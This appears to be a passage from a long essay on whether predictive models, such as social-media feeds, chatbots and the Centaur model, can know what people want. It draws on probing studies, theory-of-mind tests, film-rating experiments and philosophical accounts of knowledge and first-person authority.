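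Whether a model knows a claim can depend on which account of knowledge we use. Fierro and colleagues asked a small language model, Llama-3-8B, about platypuses. It answered that they are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model fails the true-belief test. It passes the justification test because it could explain step by step why platypuses count as mammals. It also passes the predictive test because "mammals don't lay eggs" is true of nearly every mammal.

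A feed's model meets part of the strict true-belief standard for knowing that the midnight viewer will watch, because the claim is true and the model is confident of it. The standard also requires confidence in everything that follows from the claim, such as that he won't be asleep at five past twelve, and the model has no way to represent sleep. But no person believes everything that follows from her beliefs either, so the standard may require too much. The model can't even express confidence that the viewer wants something, because it outputs only probabilities of acts. A chatbot can at least state that he wants something, and researchers can then check its other answers for consistency, as they did with the platypus.

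The records of similar viewers are a good reason to expect a man to watch a video, so a correct forecast seems justified as well as true. But Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that a justified belief can be true by luck. Suppose a model infers that a man likes street quarrels because he paused on a video of one for twelve seconds. He does like them, but he paused because his spouse was talking to him. The conclusion is true and this kind of evidence is usually good, yet few people would call this knowledge.

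Fierro and colleagues credit the justification account to Robert Nozick, but philosophers know him better for a different condition, which is more useful here. On Nozick's own account, someone who knows a thing would not believe it if it were false. If the midnight viewer stopped wanting the clips but kept watching out of habit, the feed's forecast would stay the same, and so would any conclusion the company drew from it about what he wants. By Nozick's standard, the company doesn't know that he wants the clips, even if he does want them.

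The other accounts are harder to apply. An extreme reading of the view that knowledge is basic would credit a model with knowing whatever it states. Timothy Williamson would reject that reading, since he holds that nobody can know something false, and Fierro and colleagues advise against using it. Linda Zagzebski's account relies on intellectual virtues, which belong to persons. She imagines a conscientious judge who convicts an innocent man on fabricated evidence, without realising that someone has put the real killer in the dock in his place. The killer goes to prison, but not because of the judge's virtue. Training is the closest a feed's model comes to aiming at the truth, and its target is always a recorded act, not a want. A click forecast that happens to match a want is therefore rather like the judge's verdict.

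The predictive account looks the most favourable to a predictive model. In *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)*, Ring (2021) proposes that all knowledge consists of predictions about what one would perceive if one acted in certain ways. "My keys are in my pocket" means roughly that if I put my hand in my pocket, I will feel them. Similarly, "he wants to sleep" might be a bundle of predictions that he would fall asleep if the phone were in another room, accept a free lock, and be annoyed if someone rang at one. Ring concentrates on an agent's knowledge of its own surroundings, so extending his idea to another person's wants is a stretch. If the extension works, a model that only predicts could still know what people want. The feed's model falls short anyway, because nearly all its predictions concern one situation, a man with the app already open.

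In the survey, 54 percent of the philosophers said that today's language models don't know anything, and 11 percent said that they do. Among the computer scientists, 31 percent said they don't and 34 percent said they do. Asked whether such models could know things in theory, 24 percent of the philosophers and 55 percent of the computer scientists said yes. The survey included only roughly 50 philosophers and 40 computer scientists, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between the two professions is wide.

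### Low error for a poor reason

In *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, Kearney and Pilarski (2019) tested whether a model that has been right for long enough counts as knowing something, however it works. They used recordings of a person controlling a robotic arm. Two programs predicted the angle of the arm's elbow over roughly the next two and a half seconds. More precisely, they predicted a sum of future angles, in which each moment counted 1 percent less than the one before. The programs had the same learning rule and target, and differed only in how they summarised the incoming data.

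The first program's output rose and fell ahead of the elbow angle. The second program's output followed the current angle, so it never anticipated anything. Yet the second program had the lower error, both from moment to moment and over the whole trial. If accuracy were all that mattered, the second program would have the better claim to knowledge.

The same can happen on a feed. Suppose a man watches twenty clips and then leaves. One model forecasts after every clip that he will keep watching, so it is wrong once in twenty forecasts. Another detects signs of restlessness and forecasts that he will leave after the eighteenth, nineteenth and twentieth clips, so it is wrong twice. The first model makes half as many errors, but only the second model's forecasts contain any information about when he has had enough.

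The robot-arm case draws on a puzzle that the philosopher Alvin Goldman published in 1976. Henry drives through a district full of fake barns, which are only fronts but look real from the road. By chance he looks at the one real barn and correctly thinks it is a barn. His eyesight is good, but most philosophers deny that he knows this, because he would have thought the same about any of the fakes. Henry judges barns very reliably across the whole country but unreliably within this district, so unreliability explains his lack of knowledge only if we measure it within the district. Kearney and Pilarski argue that predictions have the same problem. A forecast's accuracy depends on the set of situations in which someone measures it, and no fact about the world determines which set is the right one.

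The midnight viewer's feed may be very reliable on nights when he has his phone in his hand, but much less reliable if we also count the Sundays when he leaves it in the kitchen. A company that tests its model on its own logs measures the model's reliability only on the nights he used the app.

The robot-arm demonstration is small, with one set of recordings and two programs. An engineer could fairly reply that the scoring was at fault. If the score counted only the moments when the arm starts or stops moving, the program that follows the signal would probably lose. I think that reply is right, but it also supports the main point, which is that someone has to decide which moments matter before anyone can draw conclusions from the error figures.

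### Knowing how to hold attention

A predictor need not use the idea of wanting. Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. We can work from physics, or from what the thing is designed to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. We can also treat it as having beliefs and desires and ask what it would be sensible for it to do given those. Dennett called the third way the intentional stance, and he held that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable by it.

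Daniel Dennett imagined a contest between an Earthling and a Martian who can predict everything from physics. A woman answers the telephone. Her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that within the hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing by calculating the paths of a huge number of particles, and can't understand how the Earthling did it with so little information. The Martian also misses that the husband would have brought wine even if he had taken a different road or gone to a different shop.

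A feed's model is a little like the Martian, although it has far less data and makes many more mistakes. It predicts acts from other acts. A friend who understands that the midnight viewer wants to sleep can predict things he has never done, such as being pleased with a bedside clock because it lets him leave his phone charging downstairs. On Dennett's view, we could judge whether a model understands what someone wants by how widely its predictions hold and how little evidence they need.

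People also take the intentional stance towards the feed, as when someone says that TikTok knows she is sad. Dennett would allow this if it helped to predict the feed, but it usually adds little to a description of how the app picks its clips. A chatbot is a harder case, since few users could predict its replies from its design.

A successful feed could still be said to know how to keep the midnight viewer watching, even if no part of it represents what he wants. Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. An angler may know how to catch trout with a feathered hook without being able to say why it works. Kearney and Pilarski mention people with blindsight, who perform some visual tasks better than chance without believing that they can.

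Some philosophers think that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is true. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that knowing how to ride a bicycle means knowing, of some way of riding, that it is a way to ride one. If they are right, a feed that has learned to keep a man on an app by showing him quarrels knows that this is a way to keep him there. But that is a fact about what works on him, which can differ from what he wants, just as an angler's hook works because trout want food, even though the hook isn't food.

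### Looking inside a chatbot

Researchers can also look inside a language model by examining its activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply, for signs that it represents characteristics of the user. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for representations of the user's age, gender, education and social class in a version of Meta's Llama 2.

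The researchers could not find conversations with labelled users, so they had two language models write 13,900 conversations, each with a user who had a given attribute, such as a particular age. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that try to identify the attribute from the chatbot's activations. For the "reading" probes, they added an unfinished remark by the chatbot, such as "I think the age of this user is", and read the activations at that point. These probes were correct for 94 to 98 percent of conversations they had not trained on. "Control" probes, which read the activations at the end of the user's message, were correct for 91 to 96 percent.

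The researchers also changed the activations to see whether the replies changed. In one case, the chatbot had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but when they shifted its activations towards a lower-class user, it said there were no direct flights. They did this for 30 questions per attribute, shifting the activations in opposite directions, and asked GPT-4 which reply suited which kind of user. With the control probes, GPT-4 matched the replies correctly 93 to 100 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

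In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier on the words and letter sequences in the same conversations to test how well it could do without information from inside the model.

| Attribute | Words alone | Reading probe | Control probe | Words alone, across sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | no data |
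| Social class | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The word classifier still scored between 0.91 and 0.98 when it used only the user's side of the conversation. For the last column, Garg trained it on conversations written by one of the two models and tested it on conversations written by the other. The lower scores suggest that it had partly learned the writing model's style.

Garg proposes that researchers report how much of the available room for improvement a probe uses:

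share of headroom = (probe score − score from simple inputs) / (best possible score − score from simple inputs)

For gender, this is (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92), or about a quarter, but with so little headroom the result could easily be noise. The measure can also give a high result. Other researchers had probed Llama 2 for the locations of places around the world. On that task, spelling alone scored 0.61 and the better probe scored 0.91, which is about three-quarters of the headroom, so Llama 2 does seem to contain geographic information beyond what the spelling of place names reveals.

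The high probe scores therefore don't settle whether the chatbot models its user, because the synthetic users were written to reveal the attribute. Chen and colleagues argued that the probes were detecting more than the raw text, since accuracy rose in the deeper layers of the network. Garg's figures weaken that argument without refuting it. The Hawaii test is better evidence because it shows that the activations influence the replies, a causal question that Garg's method does not address. Still, a push towards words associated with poverty might change the advice about flights even in a model that does not represent its user.

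All four attributes are demographic. A chatbot could correctly infer that a user is a retired teacher without knowing what she wants. To test whether it models what she wants, researchers would need conversations in which she never says what that is, and independent evidence of it.

### Predicting acts and inferring desires

Psychologists say that someone has a theory of mind if she has a working model of how beliefs and desires produce actions. She can use it to predict what John will do from what he wants, or to infer what he wants from what he did. Since both use the same model, her predictions and inferences should agree. In *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks*, Muchovej, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether this was true of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. They checked whether its predictions of actions fitted its inferences about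 minds, not whether its answers were right by human standards.

In their main scenario, John stands beside a closed box, and a covered basket is about fifty steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. The researchers tested every combination of contents, beliefs and preferences, and recorded the probability GPT-4o gave each container. They then told it which container John chose and asked what he likes.

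An example with invented numbers shows how the two should fit together. John knows that the box holds apples and the basket oranges. Suppose a model gives these probabilities that he will walk to the basket:

- 0.95 if he likes only oranges
- 0.10 if he likes both
- 0.05 if he likes only apples

If all three tastes were equally likely beforehand and John walks to the basket, the chance that he likes only oranges is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10 + 0.05), or about 86 percent. If a model made those forecasts but its explanation was that he probably likes both fruits, the explanation would be inconsistent with the forecasts.

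GPT-4o's inferences in this scenario did not correlate positively with the ones that its own forecasts implied. The researchers repeated the test with a logically equivalent story about a man at a film festival choosing between two screenings. In that story, its inferences about desires fit its forecasts moderately well, with a correlation of 0.57, but its inferences about beliefs did not (0.03). The researchers also checked whether the mental states GPT-4o inferred would lead it to predict the act it had seen. In the film story they did so more than 80 percent of the time, but this test is easier to pass because many combinations of belief and desire lead to the same one of two acts. GPT-4o's answers in the two stories were also not consistently related to each other.

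These results are for one model from May 2024 and may not hold for newer ones, but the same method can be used to test those. A company might one day use the same language model to forecast a user's clicks and to describe what the user wants. If the forecasts and descriptions are unconnected, accurate forecasts would be no reason to trust the descriptions.

### Centaur and simulated audiences

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata et al., *Nature*, 2025) describes Centaur, the model used in the largest test of how far prediction goes towards understanding people. The researchers wrote out 160 psychological experiments in plain language, with more than ten million choices by some 60,000 people, and further trained a large version of Llama to predict the choices. They then tested it on people whose choices were not in its training data, and on experiments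 that differed from those it was trained on.

The table shows roughly what probability each model gave to the choice that a person actually made. (The figures are geometric means, calculated from the log-likelihoods that Binz and colleagues report.)

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
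| Familiar task, new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Familiar kind of gambling task, but with three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers could compare them. They also ran Centaur by itself in some experiments, adding each of its choices to the history it used for the next. In one game, it averaged 54.1 and people averaged 52.8. In another, people differ in whether they plan ahead or repeat what was last rewarded, and Centaur's runs showed a similar spread.

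Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur was using shortcuts. They took the four tasks on which it did best and removed information that a person would need. Without the instructions, Centaur still predicted choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. Given only the past choices, it still did significantly better on two. People tend to repeat or alternate their choices, so their past key presses partly predict the next one, whatever the task. Some of Centaur's accuracy may come from the kind of signal-following that gave Kearney and Pilarski's second program its low error.

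Liu and Ding also replaced the instructions with an order always to press J. Centaur kept predicting varied choices, and they concluded that it doesn't really understand instructions. This seems too strong, because Centaur's input showed a participant who kept pressing other keys, and a sensible human observer would also have predicted that he would keep ignoring the order. Centaur did significantly better with the original instructions in every task, so it was making some use of them.

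Other critics object to the conclusions drawn from Centaur's predictions. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that nobody tested it severely, that it behaves in wildly implausible ways under simple changes to an experiment, and that successful prediction isn't explanation. *Science* (2025) reported critics' complaints that it can recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman speed. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call it a step towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition". They say a real theory of memory rules some things out, such as memories that become easier to retrieve over time. Centaur could learn to reproduce that pattern as readily as the human one. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur was right about human players in a set of economic games 64 percent of the time but about artificial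 players only 35 percent, which suggests that what it learned is specific to people. That doesn't answer Orr and colleagues' objection that different training data would have made it specific to something else.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system that thinks and one that doesn't could both pass a test that measures only outputs. Binz and colleagues also examined Centaur's internal activity and found that it predicted human brain scans better after the model was trained on choices. Orr and colleagues consider that match speculative.

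Although Centaur does not provide a theory, it can still help people develop one. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents designed experiments, ran them on 25 participants at a time simulated by Centaur, and built theories from the results. The paper reports that such theories can carry over to people, and it checks them against ten human experiments that the agents had not used.

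Whether a simulated participant can replace a real one depends on whether the researcher is studying a group or an individual. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) reconstructs published experiments with ten language models as the participants and checks whether the simulated groups reproduce the human findings. This tests only whether the models match an audience, since a simulated group could show the same average bias as a real one even if none of its members answered like any particular person. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tests the model Centaur more strictly by having it respond to its own earlier choices, without a real person's record to correct it.

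Developers hope to move closer to modeling individuals. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes work on simulating a chosen profile, for example a 30-year-old with strong obsessive-compulsive traits doing a planning task. But many people fit that description. A more detailed profile would fit fewer people, and the model could still be wrong about nearly all of them.

### Telling wants from habits

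Psychologists have experiments that distinguish acting out of desire from acting out of habit. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets repellent by pairing them with illness. Rats with moderate training pressed less when they next saw the lever, but rats with extensive training kept pressing, which Adams attributed to habit. A model that predicted lever presses would have done equally well on both groups until the pellets became repellent.

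In a 2011 study by David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues, people who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much of it there when it was a week old as when it was fresh, although they said they disliked the stale popcorn. People with the same habit ate less of the stale popcorn than the fresh when they were in a meeting room, and so did cinema-goers who had to eat with their non-dominant hand.

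A company could try both kinds of change on the midnight viewer. It could change the value of the clips, for instance by telling him that actors had staged the quarrels. If he wanted to see real anger, he should then watch less, and a model that understood this would predict the drop before it appeared in the data. Or the company could leave the clips alone and change the interface, by switching off autoplay, replacing the thumbnails with plain titles, or making him search for what he wants. Typing "car park fight" into an empty search box is much better evidence of a want than staying for the next clip. A model that has learned only his habits should lose most of its accuracy when the interface changes, while one that has learned what he wants should lose less. Centaur's test with magic carpets has this form, though Liu and Ding's results show that it needs a control. The model shouldn't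 have data on how he uses the new interface before it makes its predictions, or it may simply learn the new habit.

Engineers could test whether a model knows a particular viewer or only people like him by replacing his history with that of another man of the same age and general tastes. If the model's forecasts for the first viewer get hardly any worse, it was relying on what the two men have in common.

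None of these experiments would be conclusive. Some habits survive a change of interface, such as opening the same app on a new phone, and some wants disappear with the old interface because it helped to create them. Even a want that survives every change of interface may be one the man would rather not have.

Endorsement therefore needs its own test, over a longer period. A company could offer its users a lock that closes the app at midnight, turn it on by default for a random half of them, and have the model predict each person's setting three months later. Many people would keep the default out of inertia, so the informative users are those who take the trouble to change the setting at a calm hour of the day and leave it changed. If the model could predict who they would be, using only data from before the lock existed, there would be some reason to say it knows what they want to want.

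## Can a model know people's tastes better than they do?

A model may know little about what a person wants and still know more about it than he does. *Better than they know themselves?* (Razinsky, 2023) attributes a strong version of this idea to technology entrepreneurs, companies and journalists, who argue that algorithms understand people better than people understand themselves. Suppose the midnight viewer tells himself every evening that he will be asleep by half past eleven, while the feed's model gives a 90 percent chance that he will be watching clips. The model then forecasts his evenings better than he does, but a claim about his tastes needs different evidence because it concerns how much he will like something.

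### Likes, jokes and speed dates

In 2015, Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell found that a program given only the pages a person had "liked" on Facebook could guess that person's answers to a personality questionnaire more accurately than friends, family or spouses could. *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being*, which reuses the program's predictions, describes the method as a cross-validated regression, meaning that the program learned which Likes went with which traits in one part of the sample, then made predictions for people it had not learned from.

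That contest measured accuracy against each person's own answers, so it could show that the program judged people more accurately than their friends did, but not more accurately than they judged themselves. Youyou and her co-authors did report that the program predicted some facts about people's lives better than their own answers did. That is closer to the popular claim, but it still doesn't concern what anyone wants or enjoys. The predictions were probably also less precise than "better than a spouse" suggests. *Toward Psychoinformatics* reports that in an earlier study of more than 58,000 Facebook users, predictions from Likes had correlations of 0.29 to 0.43 with the main personality traits. A correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16 percent of the variation between people.

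*Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested a recommender system on a task that should have favoured humans, predicting which jokes someone will find funny. The system did better than strangers, friends and family. *It's No Joke*, a summary of a *Forbes* article, mentions 33 jokes and 75 pairs of people, including spouses and close friends, and there too the system predicted better than other people did. Nobody asked people to predict which jokes they would find funny themselves, which would be hard to do without hearing the jokes.

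The best evidence for the claim comes from an experiment that didn't use a computer. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009), Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked 25 undergraduates to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. According to *Time*, some women saw the man's photograph and a short profile with his age, height, home town and favourite films and books. Others saw only another woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of her own date with him. The women who saw only the rating made more accurate predictions. The result was the same when 88 undergraduates predicted how they would feel about an evaluation by a peer, although people expected the opposite. Gilbert concluded in Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009) that another person's enjoyment is a better guide than any information about the experience itself. Grantome's record of a later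 research grant reports a replication in Korea, and adds that strangers' reports were as useful as friends', although people trusted friends more.

Collaborative filtering works on the same principle, with millions of strangers instead of one. But Gilbert compared two kinds of information, and the women in both groups made their own forecasts. Those given a photograph and a list of favourites also knew much less about the man than people usually know about a film before they watch it. If some men are better company than others for almost everyone, another woman's rating would reveal that. Her rating would be less useful where tastes differ more.

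### The parts of a rating

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, tested people's forecasts of their own enjoyment against recommender systems directly. They start from a simple equation for the rating that member i gives to film m:

y_im = q_m + μ_i + τ_im + ε_im

Here q is the film's general appeal, μ is how generously the member rates films, τ is how well this film suits this member, and ε is everything particular to the occasion, such as her mood, her company and the difficulty of expressing her reaction as a star rating.

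In an invented example, a woman is about to watch a war film. The film's general appeal is 3.4 stars, and she usually gives films 0.3 more than other members do. She has marked down other war films, which lowers the film's match with her tastes by 0.2, but she loved the novel behind this one, which raises the match by 1.2. The match therefore adds 1.0. A neighbour's party that night lowers her rating by 0.2. Her rating is 3.4 + 0.3 + 1.0 − 0.2, or 4.5.

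Nobody can predict the neighbour's party, but a recommender with millions of ratings can estimate well both the film's appeal and how generously she rates. It can also estimate the part of the match that her ratings have revealed, which here is her dislike of war films. It would therefore predict 3.4 + 0.3 − 0.2, or 3.5. She knows about the novel, and if she also judged everything else correctly, she would predict 4.7. In practice, she has to guess the film's general appeal from reviews and gossip, and she may misjudge her own reaction.

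In the equation's terms, if people's ratings have already revealed nearly all of the match, asking them adds almost nothing to the data. Chen, Zheng and Zhu contrast this with a view they take from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that much useful knowledge is about particular circumstances known only to scattered individuals, and that no central authority can collect all of it.

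### People against recommenders

A laboratory at the University of Minnesota runs MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommender. Members watch films elsewhere and rate them on the site from half a star to five stars, and MovieLens predicts their ratings of films they have not rated. From March 2023 to May 2024, the laboratory used the home page to ask members whether they had seen a particular film. Those who hadn't could say how they expected to rate it and how sure they were.

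Members made 26,020 such guesses. In 551 cases, from 277 members, the same person rated the film at least a day later, typically after about two months. The researchers excluded earlier ratings because most came within half an hour of the guess, too soon to have watched the film, so those members had probably just remembered seeing it.

The researchers compared the guesses with MovieLens's own predictions and with those of recommenders they trained on up to 33 million ratings. One recommender used matrix factorisation, and another used the member's ratings of the 20 most similar films. A third, the "combined model", used all the machine predictions together with facts about the film and the member. The trained recommenders had every rating the member had entered before the guess.

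| Forecaster | Correlation with later rating | Correlation after removing the averages | Average miss, in stars | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The member | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Combined model | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Similar films | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 56% |
| The film's average rating | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 62% |

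People predicted their own ratings better than any of the machines. The middle column removes what the film's average rating and the member's average rating would predict, so it mostly reflects the match between film and member. People did clearly better there too, which means they were doing more than recognising good films.

MovieLens did so badly partly because about four in five of the sampled films came from the hundred it had ranked highest for that member. Its predictions for those films were therefore nearly all high and close together. Among 60 films from a broader selection, the correlation for its predictions rose to 0.54, though the correlation for the members' own predictions rose to 0.84. But a recommender's main purpose is to sort a person's most promising films, and MovieLens did that only slightly better than chance.

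A recommender could also combine the member's guess with its own data. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu added the guess to everything the combined model used, its mean squared error fell 26 percent, from 0.921 to 0.685. Adding all the machine information to a forecast based on the guess and the member's certainty produced no clear gain. Members' guesses about other films, even similar ones, didn't help much either, so a platform would have to ask about the film in question to get the benefit.

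### Choosing between two films

The last column of the table is the most relevant to a feed, which has to choose between items for one person but doesn't need to know how many stars they would give each one. The researchers took every pair of films that a member later rated differently and checked which forecasts put them in the right order. Members ordered 72 percent of the pairs correctly, and the trained recommenders 64 to 67 percent. Only 77 members had rated at least two films differently, so the gap could be due to chance, but members could also be better by a useful margin.

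Some of what people know about their own enjoyment may not help them choose a film. Among those 77 members, the members' own guesses had a squared error 0.12 lower than the combined model's. About 0.09 of this came from predicting each member's average rating more accurately, and only 0.02 came from predicting how a member's ratings would differ between films. All three figures are uncertain, but they suggest that people sometimes know how much they will enjoy the films they watch on average without knowing which one they will enjoy more.

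The results also varied with the time between guess and rating. When at least 90 days passed, members put only 56 percent of pairs in the right order, compared with 66 percent for matrix factorisation and 73 percent for the similar-films method, though this comparison included just 27 members. On correlation, a simpler measure, people still did better than the models even after six months.

The trained recommenders did at least as well as people on old films with many ratings. This result came from unusual cases in which a member said she hadn't seen a film that she had rated at least a month earlier, and typically about four years earlier. Her guess at her rating had a correlation of 0.67 with her old rating, while the recommenders, which did not have that rating, reached 0.70 and 0.73. The typical film in this group was 23 years old and had nearly 19,000 ratings, about twice as many as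 in the main sample, and the typical member had rated almost 2,000 films. With that much data, a member's ratings had probably revealed most of her taste. Among the least-rated third of films in the main sample, however, members reached 0.65 and matrix factorisation 0.41.

People who predict that they'll give a film four stars may later do so to be consistent. The forgotten films also avoid this problem, because people had rated them years before making their predictions. A trace of memory might still have helped them predict those ratings, even though they believed the films were new to them.

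### Who answered, and what they went on to watch

Members of the site, which is for film enthusiasts, ignored 98.8 percent of the prompts. Those who answered had probably thought more about their tastes than most people who use streaming services. The main results use only 2.1 percent of the guesses, because members seldom watched and rated the films they had been asked about.

Members were also more likely to rate films they expected to like. They later rated 10.2 percent of the films for which they had predicted five stars, but only 0.6 percent of those for which they had predicted one. Suppose a woman predicts five stars for a thriller, sees a dull trailer the next day and never watches it. Her guess was probably too high, but the data contain no rating to compare it with. If many bad guesses are left out this way, people will look better at forecasting than they are.

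Chen, Zheng and Zhu tried to correct for this by giving more weight to the kinds of guesses that members rarely followed up. The members' lead grew slightly, with a correlation of 0.75 against 0.53 for matrix factorisation. But the correction can use only recorded data, such as the guess, the member's certainty and the film's popularity, so it can't account for the dull trailer. A better experiment would assign people films to watch after they had made their predictions.

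Stronger recommenders might also close the gap. The trained recommenders used standard methods, and the researchers did not test newer ones based on deep learning or language models. Even matrix factorisation, an old method, improved from 0.42 to 0.54 when it had the member's latest ratings. A short-video app has far more reactions from each user than MovieLens has, though they are mostly pauses and swipes rather than considered ratings.

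The results therefore refute the general claim that a recommender knows people's tastes better than they do, but narrower versions may still be true. A good recommender may match a film enthusiast at choosing between two films for her, and beat her on old favourites. It may have a greater advantage over people who pay less attention to what they like. But people can rate a guilty pleasure highly, so even a perfect forecast of their ratings wouldn't show what they endorse.

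### Making up one's own mind

Even if a model did have the better record, it would still be unclear whether people should defer to it about their own minds. When someone says that she is bored or would like some tea, we normally believe her without asking for evidence. Philosophers call this first-person authority. Casey Doyle, in *There's Something About Authority*, defines it as a presumption that what a person says about her current conscious state is true. Anyone disputing what she says has to explain how she went wrong. In *Still Pessimistic About First-Person Authority*, a reply to Doyle and another philosopher, Wolfgang Barz doubts that anyone has yet found a definition that is both correct and philosophically significant.

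On this definition, a model's record of accurate predictions would not be enough to overrule someone. If the midnight viewer says at the time that he wants to sleep, a company that replies "people like you want clips" has not explained how he could be mistaken. The company might have a better case if it could show that he says this every night to please his wife.

In *Listening to Algorithms* (2024), as Brown reports the argument, Doyle goes further and objects to people letting an algorithm's output override their own judgment about themselves. His example is Amazon's Halo, a wristband that estimated its wearer's emotions from her tone of voice. It would be strange for her to cite the band's reading as her grounds for saying she is angry. Such devices work the way insurers do when they set a young man's premium from the accident records of other young men. But what a person believes, wants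 and intends is up to her. Someone who settles these questions by consulting statistics about similar people has, in Doyle's words, surrendered "the job of making up our own minds". He compares this with courts' use of predictive algorithms, which critics complain amounts to guilt by membership in a group.

*More than Just a Passing Cognitive Show* makes a related argument about attitudes that respond to our judgments, such as beliefs. If we could learn about these attitudes only by observing ourselves, we would be estranged from them, as if we were watching a film of our own inner lives.

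The argument is strongest for intentions and for the desires a person endorses. If the midnight viewer asks himself whether he wants to go on living like this, a 90 percent forecast that he will watch tonight doesn't settle the question, because he is asking what to do about the habit. The argument is weaker for enjoyment. People don't decide whether a film will bore them, so a woman who trusts a recommender's prediction of three stars hasn't given up a decision that was hers to make. Even anger, Doyle's own example, is only partly up to the angry person, and someone who is shouting may realize he is angry only after everyone else in the room has.

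Razinsky also thinks that predicting a person better would not amount to knowing them better. He accepts that algorithms could know more facts about people than people know about themselves. But he argues that our relation to ourselves helps to make us who we are, and that our blind spots are part of that relation, so perfect knowledge that bypassed them would not be knowledge of us as subjects. This seems right about what it is like to be someone, but it is less convincing as a reason to dismiss the information. A doctor who notices a patient's drinking problem before he does knows something important about him, even if she knows little else.

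### Learning about oneself from a feed

Brown replies to Doyle that people can learn from a recommender without deferring to it. He describes Hao, a fictional bisexual man in his mid-forties who has been with his wife since his early twenties and whose attraction to men has faded into the background. Hao notices that his feeds include a lot of content for LGBTQ+ people, concludes that his behaviour must resemble theirs, and begins to want to explore that side of himself. Brown compares him with Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify offered her a playlist described as "sapphic".

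Both of them use the recommendations to raise a question, which they then answer themselves. Brown notes that Doyle's argument applies only to pure deference, in which someone accepts the algorithm's output without weighing other evidence. Brown also defends the use of statistics about similar people. Someone deciding whether to have a child can sensibly ask how parenthood has turned out for people with lives and personalities like hers, though philosophers disagree about how much such reports can help when the experience may change her.

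House's story shows that this can happen, but not how often. The New World's *Everyday philosophy on knowing yourself* points out that plenty of people who enjoy such films and music are not gay or bisexual. Suppose that 50 women in 1,000 are bisexual, and that Netflix recommends many series of this kind to 30 of them and to 95 of the others. A woman with those recommendations then has a 24 percent chance of being bisexual (30 out of 125). That is much higher than the 5 percent for all women in this example, so the recommendations might be worth some thought, but they would be a poor reason to conclude that she is bisexual. The 95 women are also unlikely to write articles about their recommendations, so published stories would tend to come from the 30.

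Hao also doesn't know why the recommender showed him what it did. He assumes it was responding to his behaviour, but if he lives in the Castro, a San Francisco neighbourhood with many LGBTQ+ residents, it might have relied mainly on his location. Similarly, some Black viewers thought in 2018 that Netflix was choosing films for them by race, but according to Brown the pattern was an unintended effect of optimising for engagement.

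The mistake may do Hao little harm. He already knew that he was bisexual, so he can think about what that means to him regardless of what prompted him to. Brown's other invented case is more worrying. Farah grew up in a conservative Muslim family and now considers herself progressive. When her feeds fill with content for conservative Muslim women, she concludes that she still behaves like one, and she spends less time with her relatives to change that. But if she was shown this content because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with a large Muslim population, she has withdrawn from her family to get rid of a trait she may not have.

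Brown therefore wants recommendations to come with explanations more detailed than "users like you enjoyed this". Hao and Farah would need to know whether "like you" refers to what they watch or where they live, and how much each counts. Engineers still struggle to explain the most complex models in a way that is both accurate and understandable. An explanation would also cover only why an item appeared, so if Farah learned that the system had relied on her viewing, she would still have to work out why she had watched those videos.

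Giving users more control could also remove the surprises that Brown values. If Spotify had played only what House asked for, it would probably never have offered her the sapphic playlist. He suggests that a recommender could instead tell people about a pattern and ask what they want done about it. For example, it could tell them that they often engage with posts popular among LGBTQ+ users and ask whether they would like more. House could then have said yes, said no, or taken time to think about why it was asking.

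## What would make such knowledge dangerous?

A sleep coach and a betting company could both know that the midnight viewer acts on impulse late at night. He told the coach, and the company worked it out from the times of his bets. The coach suggests that he charge his phone in the kitchen, while the company sends him an offer at ten past twelve. Both know the same fact and are equally sure of it, so the danger must come from some other difference between them.

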